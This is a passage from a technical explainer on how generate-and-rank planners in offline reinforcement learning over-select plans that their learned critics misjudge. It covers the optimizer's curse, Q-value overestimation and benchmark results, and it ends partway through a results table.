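# How Planners Exploit Learned Value Functions in Offline Reinforcement Learning

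## How does a planner trained on recorded data choose what to do?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, a program that controls something, should act to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent usually learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience and acts in the real environment only after training has ended. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients, but hospitals hold long records of past treatment.

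Some offline agents plan by generating a set of possible futures at every step, scoring each one with a learned function called the critic, and acting on the one with the highest score. Much of the trouble with these agents comes from choosing the highest-scoring future.

### A ball in a maze

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a task called Maze2D, in which a ball must travel through a walled maze to a fixed goal. The recordings come from a hand-written controller that drove the ball along waypoints to one random spot after another. None of these trips aimed at the test goal in particular, so an agent has to assemble its route from pieces of different trips. If one recorded trip runs from A to B and another from B to C, the agent can join them into a route from A to C that appears nowhere in the recordings. Fu and colleagues call this *stitching*.

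The *state* is the information about the present that determines what can happen next. In the Maze2D task, as described in *Diffusion Forcing* (2024), the state is four numbers, two for the ball's position and two for its velocity. An *action* is what the agent controls, which here is the ball's acceleration in two directions. The *transition dynamics*, written T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The walls are part of the dynamics because they limit where an action can take the ball. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, which in Maze2D is 1 if the ball is within 0.5 units of the goal and 0 otherwise.

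What the agent tries to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return, so a shorter route to the same reward scores higher than a longer one.

A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A *value function* predicts the return from following a policy. V(s) is the predicted return starting from state s, and Q(s, a) is the predicted return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A learned value function is also called a *critic*. In planners, the critic often scores a whole plan (a sequence of future states, with or without actions) rather than a single state or state-action pair.

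The *dataset* is the set of recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′), and the *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in it, here the waypoint controller. The dataset's *support* is the region of states and actions that it covers, regardless of how often each one appears. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a row of squares in which the behaviour policy strongly prefers to step left. A learner confined to the support can still find the best route, because the support includes the rare steps to the right, but a learner that must match the recorded frequencies cannot. The stitched route from A to C is also made entirely of supported transitions, although the whole route is new.

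### Why mistakes survive

Every learned function has errors. Suppose the critic overrates a dead end in the far corner of the maze. An agent that learns online will eventually drive the ball there and receive no reward, and this experience will lower the estimate. As Levine and colleagues explain, an offline agent cannot correct the error this way because it cannot add to its recordings. If the existing recordings do not contradict the overestimate, nothing will reveal the error until the agent is in use.

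They also bound how many mistakes this can cause. Suppose a learner imitates correct actions over a task of H steps, with error rate ε on the kind of states it trained on. If it learns only from a fixed set of states, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If it can visit the states its own policy leads to and get correct labels there, the guarantee grows with Hε. For a 300-step route and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 90 and 0.3. These are worst-case bounds for imitation, not planning, but the mechanism is general. One mistake takes the ball somewhere the data do not cover, where the original error rate no longer applies.

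### Where the candidate plans come from

An older way to plan is to learn a one-step model of the dynamics and let an optimiser search for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) observed in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that this combination rarely works as intended, because a powerful optimiser finds flaws in the learned model and produces plans that resemble adversarial examples (inputs tuned until a network gives a wrong output). A planner can instead learn a generator of whole trajectories from the recordings and plan by sampling from it.

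Janner, Li and Levine (2021) took this route in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* with a system called the Trajectory Transformer. They split each recorded trajectory into tokens for states, actions and rewards, and trained a small network of the type used in language models to continue the sequence. To plan, the system extends several partial trajectories at once and keeps those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted return to come. Because the network generates actions and states together, the candidates tend to stay near recorded behaviour, which the paper presents as a protection against exploiting the model.

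Diffuser (Janner et al., 2022) uses a diffusion model to generate all the steps of a plan together. The model starts from a table of random numbers, with one column per time step, and a network removes a little of the noise at a time until the table looks like a trajectory from the dataset. A flow model instead learns a velocity that carries a random starting point along a continuous path to a realistic sample, often in fewer steps. Fresh noise gives a different plan, so both kinds of model can generate as many candidates as the planner needs. In Diffuser, each round of noise removal makes only neighbouring time steps consistent with each other, and the whole plan becomes coherent over many rounds. This helps with stitching, which means combining parts of different trajectories. After training on straight paths alone, Diffuser could produce V-shaped ones that switch from one line to another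 where they cross.

In the maze experiments, Diffuser used no critic. Janner and colleagues fixed the start and the goal, and the model filled in everything between. Diffuser's normalised scores (0 for a random policy, 100 for a reference expert) were 113.9, 121.5 and 123.0 on the three mazes, while implicit Q-learning, the best of the earlier algorithms they compared, reached at most 58.6. This suggests that a generator alone can learn much of what is needed to plan in a maze. Most tasks have no known final state, so the planner needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones. For these tasks, Diffuser used guidance, which steers the sample towards higher predicted return as the noise is removed.

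### One decision, step by step

Generate-and-rank, also called best-of-N, compares finished plans without changing how the generator produces them. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models for *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* and arrived at a planner of this kind, Diffusion Veteran. It has three separately trained networks: a generator, a critic and an inverse dynamics model.

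1. The generator samples N plans, 50 by default. Every plan begins at the ball's current state, and the rest of each plan comes from its own random noise.
2. The critic assigns each plan τ_i a predicted return, J(τ_i).
3. The planner keeps the plan with the largest J and discards the others.
4. The inverse dynamics model takes the current state and the next state in the winning plan, and outputs the action that should lead from one to the other.
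5. The ball receives that action. The planner observes where the ball has ended up and begins again at step 1.

A planner can generate only states, then use an *inverse dynamics model* to infer the action that leads from one state to the next. The dataset contains many pairs of states labeled with the true action between them, so this model can be trained by supervised learning. Alternatively, the planner can generate actions along with the states and execute the first action directly. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that the two designs performed about equally well in Maze2D, but planning only states worked significantly better on robots with many joints. They also found that it usually helps to space the planned states several time steps apart, so that a plan with the same number of states reaches further ahead.

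Any improvement over the behaviour policy has to come from the critic's ranking. With N = 1 the critic has no effect, and the generator produces more of what the recordings contain, so in Maze2D the ball would keep wandering from spot to spot. On eight tasks with a simulated robot hand, Lu and colleagues measured an average score of 60.9 for sampling without selection or guidance, and 69.5 with selection. The gap is modest, perhaps because half of those datasets came from an expert policy and left little to improve.

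### Two kinds of critic

A critic can learn from *recorded returns*. For every step in the dataset, one adds up the discounted rewards that followed and trains a network to predict that sum from the states of the recorded trajectory. Diffusion Veteran uses such a critic. Its maze tasks have a penalty of 1 per time step, so the return reflects how long the ball took. Because the training targets are real outcomes, this critic is comparatively easy to learn. But as Janner and colleagues (2021) point out, they are outcomes of the behaviour policy and generally don't match what the planner would achieve. For example, the score of a plan that ends halfway to the goal includes the results of whatever the waypoint controller tended to do next, and it often went somewhere other than the goal.

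A *bootstrapped Q-function* learns from its own later estimates. In the simplest version the training target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the network as it currently stands. To compare the two critics, suppose that reaching C pays 1 and ends the episode, that the recorded trips from A to B and from B to C each take 50 steps, and that γ = 0.99. The trip from A to B never earned anything, so its recorded return is 0. A bootstrapped Q-function first learns that B is worth about 0.61, from the trip that went on to C, and then passes this back along the other trip until A is worth about 0.37. It has done the stitching inside the value function.

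Errors propagate the same way. If the network wrongly values B at 1.0, A's value becomes 0.61. The maximum in the target also covers actions that may never appear in the dataset for state s′, and the network's values for those actions are extrapolations. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Kumar and others in which an actor-critic algorithm (one that trains a policy against a Q-function) learned to control a simulated running robot from fixed data. The policy's real return rose and then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

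Recorded returns are therefore the safer target, but sometimes they contain too little information to plan with. Janner and colleagues (2021) had this problem on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot replaces the ball and receives a reward only at the goal. They instead used a Q-function from implicit Q-learning, and the planner averaged 84.0, against 63.2 for the policy that implicit Q-learning derives by its own method. With 15 runs per task, the standard errors on the largest mazes exceed 12 points, though the planner was ahead on all five datasets.

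### The benchmarks

Researchers evaluate agents trained offline by running them in simulators, because a new policy takes actions whose outcomes are not in the recorded data. Fu and colleagues' D4RL includes Maze2D and AntMaze, as well as tasks with simulated walking robots, a dexterous hand, a robot arm in a kitchen, and driving. OGBench, by Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), offers 85 datasets across eight types of environment, including the robot-arm tasks Cube and Puzzle. Puzzle requires up to 24 separate manipulations in a row. OGBench is designed for agents that must reach any goal on request, but it also has single-task variants with an ordinary reward, which recent work such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses to compare reward-maximising methods. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced a simulated robot-manipulation benchmark for lifelong learning, with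 a procedure that can generate an unlimited number of tasks.

### Plans that the environment cannot carry out

Suppose the ball is on one side of a wall, the goal is just behind it, and one of the 50 candidate plans runs straight through the wall. That plan is *infeasible*, meaning it contains a transition from s to s′ that no available action can produce, so T(s′ | s, a) = 0 for every a. When the planned states are several time steps apart, the condition applies to every sequence of actions between them. This definition is too strict to apply literally, because a sampled plan will nearly always miss the exact reachable states slightly. In practice, "infeasible" refers to errors too large for replanning to correct.

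A generator trained only on collision-free paths can still draw a path through a wall. *CHD* (2025) notes that the agent in this environment observes the ball's state but not the positions of the walls, so a wall appears in the data only as a strip that no recorded path crosses. Corridors on either side of a thin wall have almost the same coordinates, and a model that builds plans by joining familiar path fragments can join a fragment from one corridor to a fragment from the other. The resulting route is short, so a critic may well assign it a high value.

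The inverse dynamics model does not detect the problem either, because it returns an action for any pair of states. In the maze tasks, Lu and colleagues (2025) give it only the difference between the two states, which helps it generalise across locations but means that it outputs the same push for a step through a wall as for an identical step across open floor. The ball hits the wall, and the planner starts again from there, quite possibly with another plan through the same wall. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, describe this failure in what they call "generate-many, pick-one" planning, and argue that feasibility should be scored separately from value. They focus mainly on the first few transitions of a plan, which the agent is about to attempt. A wall crossing forty steps ahead does less immediate harm, since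 the planner will replan many times before the ball gets there, but it can still send the ball down the wrong corridor now.

By contrast, a plan that takes the ball twice around the maze before it reaches the goal is feasible but poor. The ball can follow it exactly, but the return will be low. The critic is meant to give such plans low scores, and one that is accurate on recorded paths should do so.

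A plan that is feasible but unfamiliar is harder to classify. Suppose every recorded trip across an open room followed the edges, and a candidate plan cuts through the middle. The dynamics allow it, and it might be the best route available. But it is hard to distinguish from the plan through the wall using the dataset alone, because both use transitions missing from the recordings. A planner that rejected everything outside the dataset's support would avoid the wall but also miss the shortcut.

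## Why does the best-scoring plan tend to be one the critic has misjudged?

A plan can score highly because it is good or because the critic overrates it, and a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan favours both kinds. This happens even if the critic's errors average zero. Whether this bias does any harm depends on which plans the critic overrates.

### The optimizer's curse

Write the critic's score for plan i as

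J_i = V_i + X_i

where V_i is the plan's true value (the return the agent would get on average by trying to follow the plan) and X_i is the critic's error. Suppose that for every plan the error averages zero. If the planner picks a plan at random, the score is right on average. If it picks the plan with the highest score, the score is too high on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and a manager picks the one that looks best. The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out, is short. Let w be the plan with the highest score and b the plan with the highest true value. Then

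J_w − V_w ≥ J_w − V_b ≥ J_b − V_b

The first inequality holds because V_w is at least as large as V_b, and the second because J_b is at least as large as J_w. The last expression is the error on plan b. The choice of b doesn't depend on the scores, so its error averages zero, and the winner's error therefore averages zero or more. The winner's error averages exactly zero only if the truly best plan always gets the top score.

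To see how large the effect is, suppose that all N plans are equally good and the critic's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The winner's expected error is then the expected maximum of N such draws, written m_N. It is 0.56 for two plans, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. A fitted formula in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.25 for N = 50 and about 3.04 for N = 500. So when a planner compares 50 equally good plans, the winner's score is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high. m_N grows slowly, always staying below √(2 ln N), and going from 50 to 500 plans adds only about 0.8.

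The expected overestimate is largest when the plans are equally good. When Smith and Winkler gave three alternatives true values of −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before, the best alternative scored highest 73% of the time and the expected overestimate fell from 0.85 to 0.54. (The original article printed 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) Candidate plans are probably close to the worst case, because they come from one generator and start from the same state, so many will be about equally good.

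The problem is smaller when the plans' errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good alternatives, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the winner's estimate is too high. If the errors always agree, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. Candidate plans share a starting state and a critic, so they also share some of their error, and the shared part shifts every score equally without affecting the choice. For equally good plans whose normal errors have correlation ρ, the expected overestimate is m_N √(1 − ρ) standard deviations. With ρ = 0.9 and N = 50, that is 0.71, compared with 2.25 for independent errors.

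The curse disappears if the scores are calibrated, meaning that plans with a score of 3 have an average true value of 3, and likewise for every other score. Smith and Winkler aim for this by having the decision maker treat each estimate as noisy evidence, combine it with a prior expectation, and compare the adjusted values. Ben-Haim objects that this method requires someone to supply the probabilities.

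A critic that learns from recorded returns does part of this adjustment automatically. The prediction that minimises squared error is an average over the outcomes of similar-looking plans, so it is already pulled towards the mean. With unlimited recordings, and candidates from the same distribution as the recordings, the critic's scores would be calibrated for those returns and the winner's score would be right on average. Real critics have limited recordings, and their candidates come from a generator instead of the environment. The second difference matters more here, because the generator can produce plans that could never have appeared in the recordings.

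### Disappointment without decline

An overestimate does not by itself hurt the agent, which receives the plan's true value whatever the critic predicted. Suppose that true values are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ_V, and that errors are independent of them with standard deviation σ_X. The best guess of a plan's true value is then its score times σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²). The winner's expected score is m_N √(σ_V² + σ_X²), and this splits into two parts:

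expected true value = m_N σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

expected error = m_N σ_X² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

The winner's expected true value and expected error both grow with N, and their ratio stays the same. If σ_V and σ_X are both 1, each is 0.82 at N = 5, 1.59 at N = 50 and 2.15 at N = 500. If the errors instead have three times the spread of the true values, the expected true value still rises, from 0.37 to 0.71 to 0.96, while the expected error grows from 3.3 to 6.4 to 8.6. Comparing more plans therefore still leads to a better choice on average, even though the critic greatly overestimates the chosen plan's value.

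In this setting, correcting the scores would not change the agent's behaviour, because multiplying every score by the same factor makes the predictions accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes only if the scores are less certain for some plans than for others. With σ_V = 1, a score of 4 with an error of standard deviation 2 corresponds to an expected true value of 0.8, while a score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 corresponds to 2.4, so the second plan is the better choice. Uncertainty penalties are meant to account for these differences in uncertainty.

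Increasing the number of candidates, N, raises the winner's score. This also makes the winner better on average, as long as plans with higher scores have higher average true value across the whole range. Performance can decline only if average true value falls as the score rises somewhere among the high scores.

Occasional very large errors can cause a downturn. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens to true value when a selector accepts only scores above a rising threshold, assuming that error is independent of true value. If large errors are rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of what passes grows without limit. The result is different if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are far more common than under a normal distribution, but true values are not.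 The highest scores then come almost entirely from error, and the expected true value of what passes eventually falls back to the average.

If the critic's errors are independent of the plans' true values, the best-scoring plan is on average at least as good as one picked at random, because a better plan is at least as likely to get the top score as a worse one. So if a planner does worse by choosing the best-scoring of 50 plans than by taking the first one it generates, the critic must be overrating bad plans in particular.

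### Why a critic overrates plans that cannot happen

Infeasible plans are the obvious candidates for misjudgment by the critic, and diffusion planners do produce them. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) shows Diffuser plans that pass through walls in the largest Maze2D maze. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, attribute some of the risk of infeasible plans to randomness in sampling, which supplies varied candidates and occasionally an impossible one. They attribute most of it to inaccurate guidance, which a generate-and-rank planner does not use.

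Training a critic on recorded returns does not penalize it for scoring these plans highly. Every trajectory in the dataset really happened, so none of them passes through a wall. The training loss depends only on the critic's predictions for recorded trajectories, so two critics that agree on all of those have the same loss, even if one gives wall-crossing plans terrible scores and the other gives them excellent ones. The usual check on held-out data does not help, because those trajectories also really happened. A critic could have a very small test error and still be badly wrong about every infeasible plan.

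The score of an infeasible plan therefore depends on how the network generalises from feasible ones, and in a maze that score is likely to be too high. In the version of the task with a penalty of 1 per time step until the ball reaches the goal, and with γ = 0.99, a route around a wall that takes 100 steps has a return of about −63. Suppose a plan through the wall takes 20 steps. In the recordings, trajectories that reached the goal in 20 steps had a return of about −18. If the critic has learned that early arrival means a high return, which is true throughout its training data, it will score the plan through the wall at about −18 too. In reality the ball pushes against the wall and keeps incurring penalties, and if it stays there the return approaches −100.

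In *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Tsuruoka (2026) note that their planner's critic learns only to predict the returns of trajectories in the dataset, and they warn that impossible plans may receive "spuriously high critic scores". Their example is a path that overlaps a wall, and they subtract a penalty for such paths before ranking. Lu and colleagues (2026) add that a single critic used for ranking must both find valuable plans and reject impossible ones, and that these goals can conflict. Estimating the value of a new plan requires extrapolating beyond the data, while judging whether it is feasible requires staying close to the data.

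Critics don't overrate every infeasible plan. A plan in which the ball jumps back and forth at random might get a very low score, because it resembles nothing that ever earned a good return. The planner never chooses such a plan, so its low score has no effect. The infeasible plans that affect the planner's choice are the ones that look like shortcuts.

### How often an infeasible plan can win

Suppose that a share e of the generator's samples is infeasible and that the samples are independent. All N candidates are feasible with probability (1 − e)^N, so the chance that at least one is infeasible is

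1 − (1 − e)^N

For e = 1%, the formula gives 1% at N = 1, 39.5% at N = 50 and 99.3% at N = 500. An infeasible plan can win only if it is among the candidates, so these figures are upper limits on how often one wins. Infeasible plans would win that often only if they always outscored all the feasible ones.

If the critic scored infeasible plans exactly as it scores the others, with the same average and spread, every candidate would have the same chance of winning. Infeasible plans would then win 1% of the time at every N, so raising N from 1 to 500 would not make the problem worse.

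However, the problem can grow with N even if the critic does not overrate infeasible plans on average. Suppose feasible plans have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, and infeasible plans have the same average score but a standard deviation of 2, because the critic is less accurate so far from its data. With e = 1%, numerical integration gives an infeasible plan the highest score about 7% of the time at N = 50 and 28% at N = 500. Because their scores vary more, infeasible plans are overrepresented among extremely high scores, and the winning score is more likely to be that high as N increases.

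A toy case shows what happens to performance at the upper limit. Let feasible plans have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the critic score them perfectly. One sample in a hundred is infeasible, always outscores the feasible plans, and has a true value of −5. The winner's expected true value is then

0.99^N m_N − 5 (1 − 0.99^N)

| N | Chance of an infeasible candidate | Expected true value if all plans were feasible | Actual expected true value |
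|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 1.42 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.87 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2.25 | −0.61 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 3.04 | −4.95 |

The result improves up to N = 8 and then declines. By N = 50, the planner would do better to take the first plan it generates, even though the critic makes no mistakes on 99% of the plans. The result declines because the best feasible plan improves more and more slowly as N increases, while the chance of drawing an infeasible plan at first grows almost in proportion to N.

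A better generator delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If only one plan in a thousand is infeasible, the expected true value peaks at about 1.90 around N = 50, then drops to −0.13 by N = 500. The decline also depends on how bad the infeasible plans are. If they are worth 0, the same as an average feasible plan, then with e = 1% performance peaks a little above N = 20 and eventually falls to that of a random plan, but not below it.

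These numbers describe a single decision. Since a real planner replans at every step, e should count only the plans whose flaws affect the next few actions. The value of e also varies by location, from high next to a thin wall to close to zero in the middle of a room. If e is 2% for half of all decisions and 0 for the other half, the average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one infeasible candidate at N = 50 is 32% instead of 39.5%.

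Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured this kind of selection on simulated robot-arm tasks. Their scores came from a simulator with deliberately added errors, so they knew which choices it got wrong. In one test, they saved 75 candidate actions at each decision, kept only those that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe, and chose the one with the best task score. This procedure chose an unsafe action in 161 decisions when all 75 candidates were available, and in 95 when it was limited to the first five. Since the states were the same and the five candidates were among the 75, the additional unsafe choices came from selecting among more candidates.

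Two details weaken this evidence. First, Khattar and colleagues left out decisions in which no candidate looked safe. These are more common with five candidates than with 75, so some of the increase may come from counting more decisions. Second, 15 times as many candidates led to only 1.7 times as many unsafe choices. The increase would have been much larger if unsafe candidates that looked safe were rare, spread evenly over the decisions and always chosen when present. They were probably chosen only some of the time, or occurred mostly in a few situations.

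The single peak in the toy case is typical of simple models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, in best-of-N, the winner's expected true value either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. The paper is about language models, but the mathematics applies to any kind of candidate. The theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose that a plan is worth 1 if its score lies between the 80th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The winner's expected value is then 0.15 at N = 1, 0.50 at N = 10, 0.10 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 5,000, so it turns twice. A single peak is guaranteed if average true value changes direction only once as the score rises. That assumption is plausible when the critic overrates one group of plans, but less safe when it overrates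 several groups to different degrees.

### The same maximisation during training

With a critic trained on recorded returns, maximisation happens only when the planner chooses a plan. Training a bootstrapped Q-function adds another maximisation, because its target uses the highest estimated value over actions. Like the choice of plan, this step selects the highest of several imperfect estimates. Later updates build on the result, so overestimates can accumulate.

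Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much a single update adds. Suppose that the n actions available in state s′ are equally good, and that the errors in their estimated values are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. The target is then too high by an average of

γ ε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this overestimate is 0.066. If every update adds this much and also carries forward the existing overestimate, the total approaches 0.066 / (1 − γ) = 6.6, in a task where the largest possible return is 1. This extreme case requires all actions to be equally good in every state, but Thrun and Schwartz expect near-ties to be common in navigation, where many small movements lead to almost equally good places. When they trained a simulated robot to reach a goal worth 1, one of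 the networks they tried often produced values that were too high by 10 or more.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if all values were too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change. In practice the overestimates differ between states, and on a long route even tiny differences matter. At the start of a 100-step route to a reward of 1 with γ = 0.99, one step of progress raises the true value by only about 0.0037, and a slightly larger overestimate in the wrong place makes going backwards look better than going forwards. By Thrun and Schwartz's calculation, again with five equally good actions, ε has to be below 0.0056 on a route of this length, and few neural networks are that accurate.

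The errors also do not have to be random or independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if a state has m equally good actions, and the value estimates are right on average over those actions but have a mean squared error of C, then the highest estimate must be too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). With ten actions and a typical error of 0.3, that is at least 0.1. They also found that DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm, consistently predicted higher returns than it obtained on six Atari games. In the two games with the most extreme overestimates, the agent's score dropped when the overestimation began. This happened even though the agents could still play the game and learn from the results. A decade later, *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

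Van Hasselt and colleagues' remedy, Double DQN, uses one set of network weights to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value. An error that makes an action look best then has less effect on its estimated value, and the change improved scores in several games. The same idea would help a generate-and-rank planner less. Scoring the winning plan with a second critic would predict its value more accurately, but the agent would still carry out the same plan. If both critics had learned from the same recordings, they might also both overrate a path through a wall.

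Offline learning adds a further source of error. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls it *extrapolation error*, meaning unrealistic value estimates for actions that the dataset lacks. The main cause is missing data. If the dataset contains nothing similar to action a′ in state s′, the estimate of Q(s′, a′) can be arbitrarily wrong. The dataset may also contain too few examples to estimate how often an action leads to each outcome. Even where data exist, training gives the most weight to the situations that the behaviour policy visited most often, which may not be the ones the new policy will face.

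A simple example is a Q-function stored as a table, with one entry for each state and action. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the optimal values for an altered environment, where any action missing from the dataset ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial table value. If the initial values are high, the learner will rank untried actions highest, and nothing in the data can correct it. A neural network extrapolates a value for these actions instead of keeping an arbitrary initial one.

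Extrapolation errors can make value estimates too high or too low, and Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the upward bias to taking the maximum over those estimates. This optimism can help an online agent explore, but an offline agent cannot correct it by trying the actions.

Their clearest experiment used a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one controlled the robot and produced the data. The other agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Since everything else was the same, the difference must come from whether an agent could test its own choices. In another experiment, the dataset came entirely from an expert. The offline agent soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, its estimates grew rapidly, and it failed to learn the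 task.

A planner that ranks its candidates with such a critic is exposed to the same errors twice. Before it compares any plans, training may already have raised the values of all the states that lead towards an overrated action. Some of the plans with inflated scores will then be feasible routes to states that are not worth reaching, so checking them against the dynamics would not reveal the problem.

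## What happens to real performance as more candidates are compared?

Isolating the effect of selection requires varying N while keeping the generator and critic fixed. Only a few studies report doing this, and they rank single actions or short sequences of actions (*action chunks*), not whole plans. Because a robot can attempt any action it samples, any drop in performance in these studies must come from executable actions that the critic overrates, not from infeasible plans.

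### Success rises, then falls

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a flow model to imitate recorded actions, froze it, and trained critics separately on the same data. At each step, their agent samples N actions from the flow model and executes the one the critics score highest.

They varied N with two of their critics on Cube-Double, an OGBench task in which a robot arm moves two cubes to goal positions. One critic came from implicit Q-learning (IQL). The other, which they call transitive, estimates the value of a long route by combining estimates for shorter ones. On Puzzle-4x4, they used the IQL critic and compared the frozen generator with one that IQL had already trained to favour high-scoring actions.

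| Success rate (%) | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube-Double, IQL critic | 5.3 | 69.3 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 62.4 |
| Cube-Double, transitive critic | 5.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 18.7 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Puzzle-4x4, frozen generator | 0.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Puzzle-4x4, critic-trained generator | 32.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 |

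As a control on Cube-Double, Lin and colleagues sampled 32 actions and executed one at random. The arm succeeded 6.7% of the time, about as often as with a single sample, as expected, because a random pick from 32 independent samples has the same distribution as one sample. Ranking the actions therefore causes both the gain and the later fall in performance.

Using the IQL critic to choose the better of two actions raises success from 5.3% to 69.3%. The gain is probably this large because the agent makes this choice at every step, so small improvements add up. Suppose that each candidate action moves the arm towards or away from the goal by a random amount with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the task needs 30 units of progress in 100 steps. Without ranking, total progress has a standard deviation of 10, so the arm succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If the agent uses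 a perfect critic to choose between two candidates at each step, average progress is 0.56 per step, or 56 in total, and the arm almost always succeeds.

The fall on Cube-Double is also too large to be noise. Performance with the IQL critic dropped by about 15 points between N = 4 and N = 32, while the reported spread of each result was only two or three points. The median decision took less than 0.53 milliseconds at every N, so computing time was no reason to stop at four. Ranking 32 candidates was still far better than not ranking them. Even the transitive critic, which lost more than half of its peak success, stayed above the random control. In the previous section's toy case, by contrast, choosing among 50 candidates was worse than taking the first.

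Puzzle-4x4 shows little evidence of a decline. The frozen generator loses less than two points after its peak, well within the spread. The critic-trained generator peaks at N = 4 (the paper's text gives 8, but its table shows 4). It later drops by about five points, which could be noise because the spread at N = 4 is 10.6 points.

Lin and colleagues attribute the declines to overrated actions from outside the data, which a larger sample is more likely to contain. The sweeps fit this explanation but do not test it directly, because they record how often the robot succeeded and not which kind of action the planner chose.

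The main results use the best N for each of 30 tasks, chosen separately from the same six values. With the IQL critic, N = 32 was best on only two tasks. N = 1 was best on four, including three of the five in AntMaze-Large, so ranking never helped on those four tasks. This is weaker evidence against large N than it seems, because even if N made no difference, noise would make N = 32 the best on only about five of the 30 tasks.

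The reported spreads also understate the uncertainty in the AntMaze results. With only one candidate, the ranked agent and the plain generator should behave the same, but on one of the tasks where N = 1 was best, the ranked agent scored 11% and the plain generator scored 24%.

### A collapse with four candidates

In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) report a much worse outcome. They worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into an action chunk for a robot. Their critic was an ensemble of ten Q-functions trained on recordings of the robot model's own attempts. They scored each chunk by averaging the ten values and subtracting half their standard deviation.

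They tested a model called MolmoAct2 on LIBERO-Pro, which runs the four LIBERO task suites under a clean condition and four altered ones. Without ranking, the model succeeded in 75.0% of episodes. When the critic chose the best of four chunks at each decision, success fell to 4.3%. Larger N made it worse:

| Suite | No ranking | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Critic's apparent advantage at N = 4, 8, 16 |
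|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224, 0.344, 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218, 0.309, 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253, 0.363, 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105, 0.137, 0.166 |

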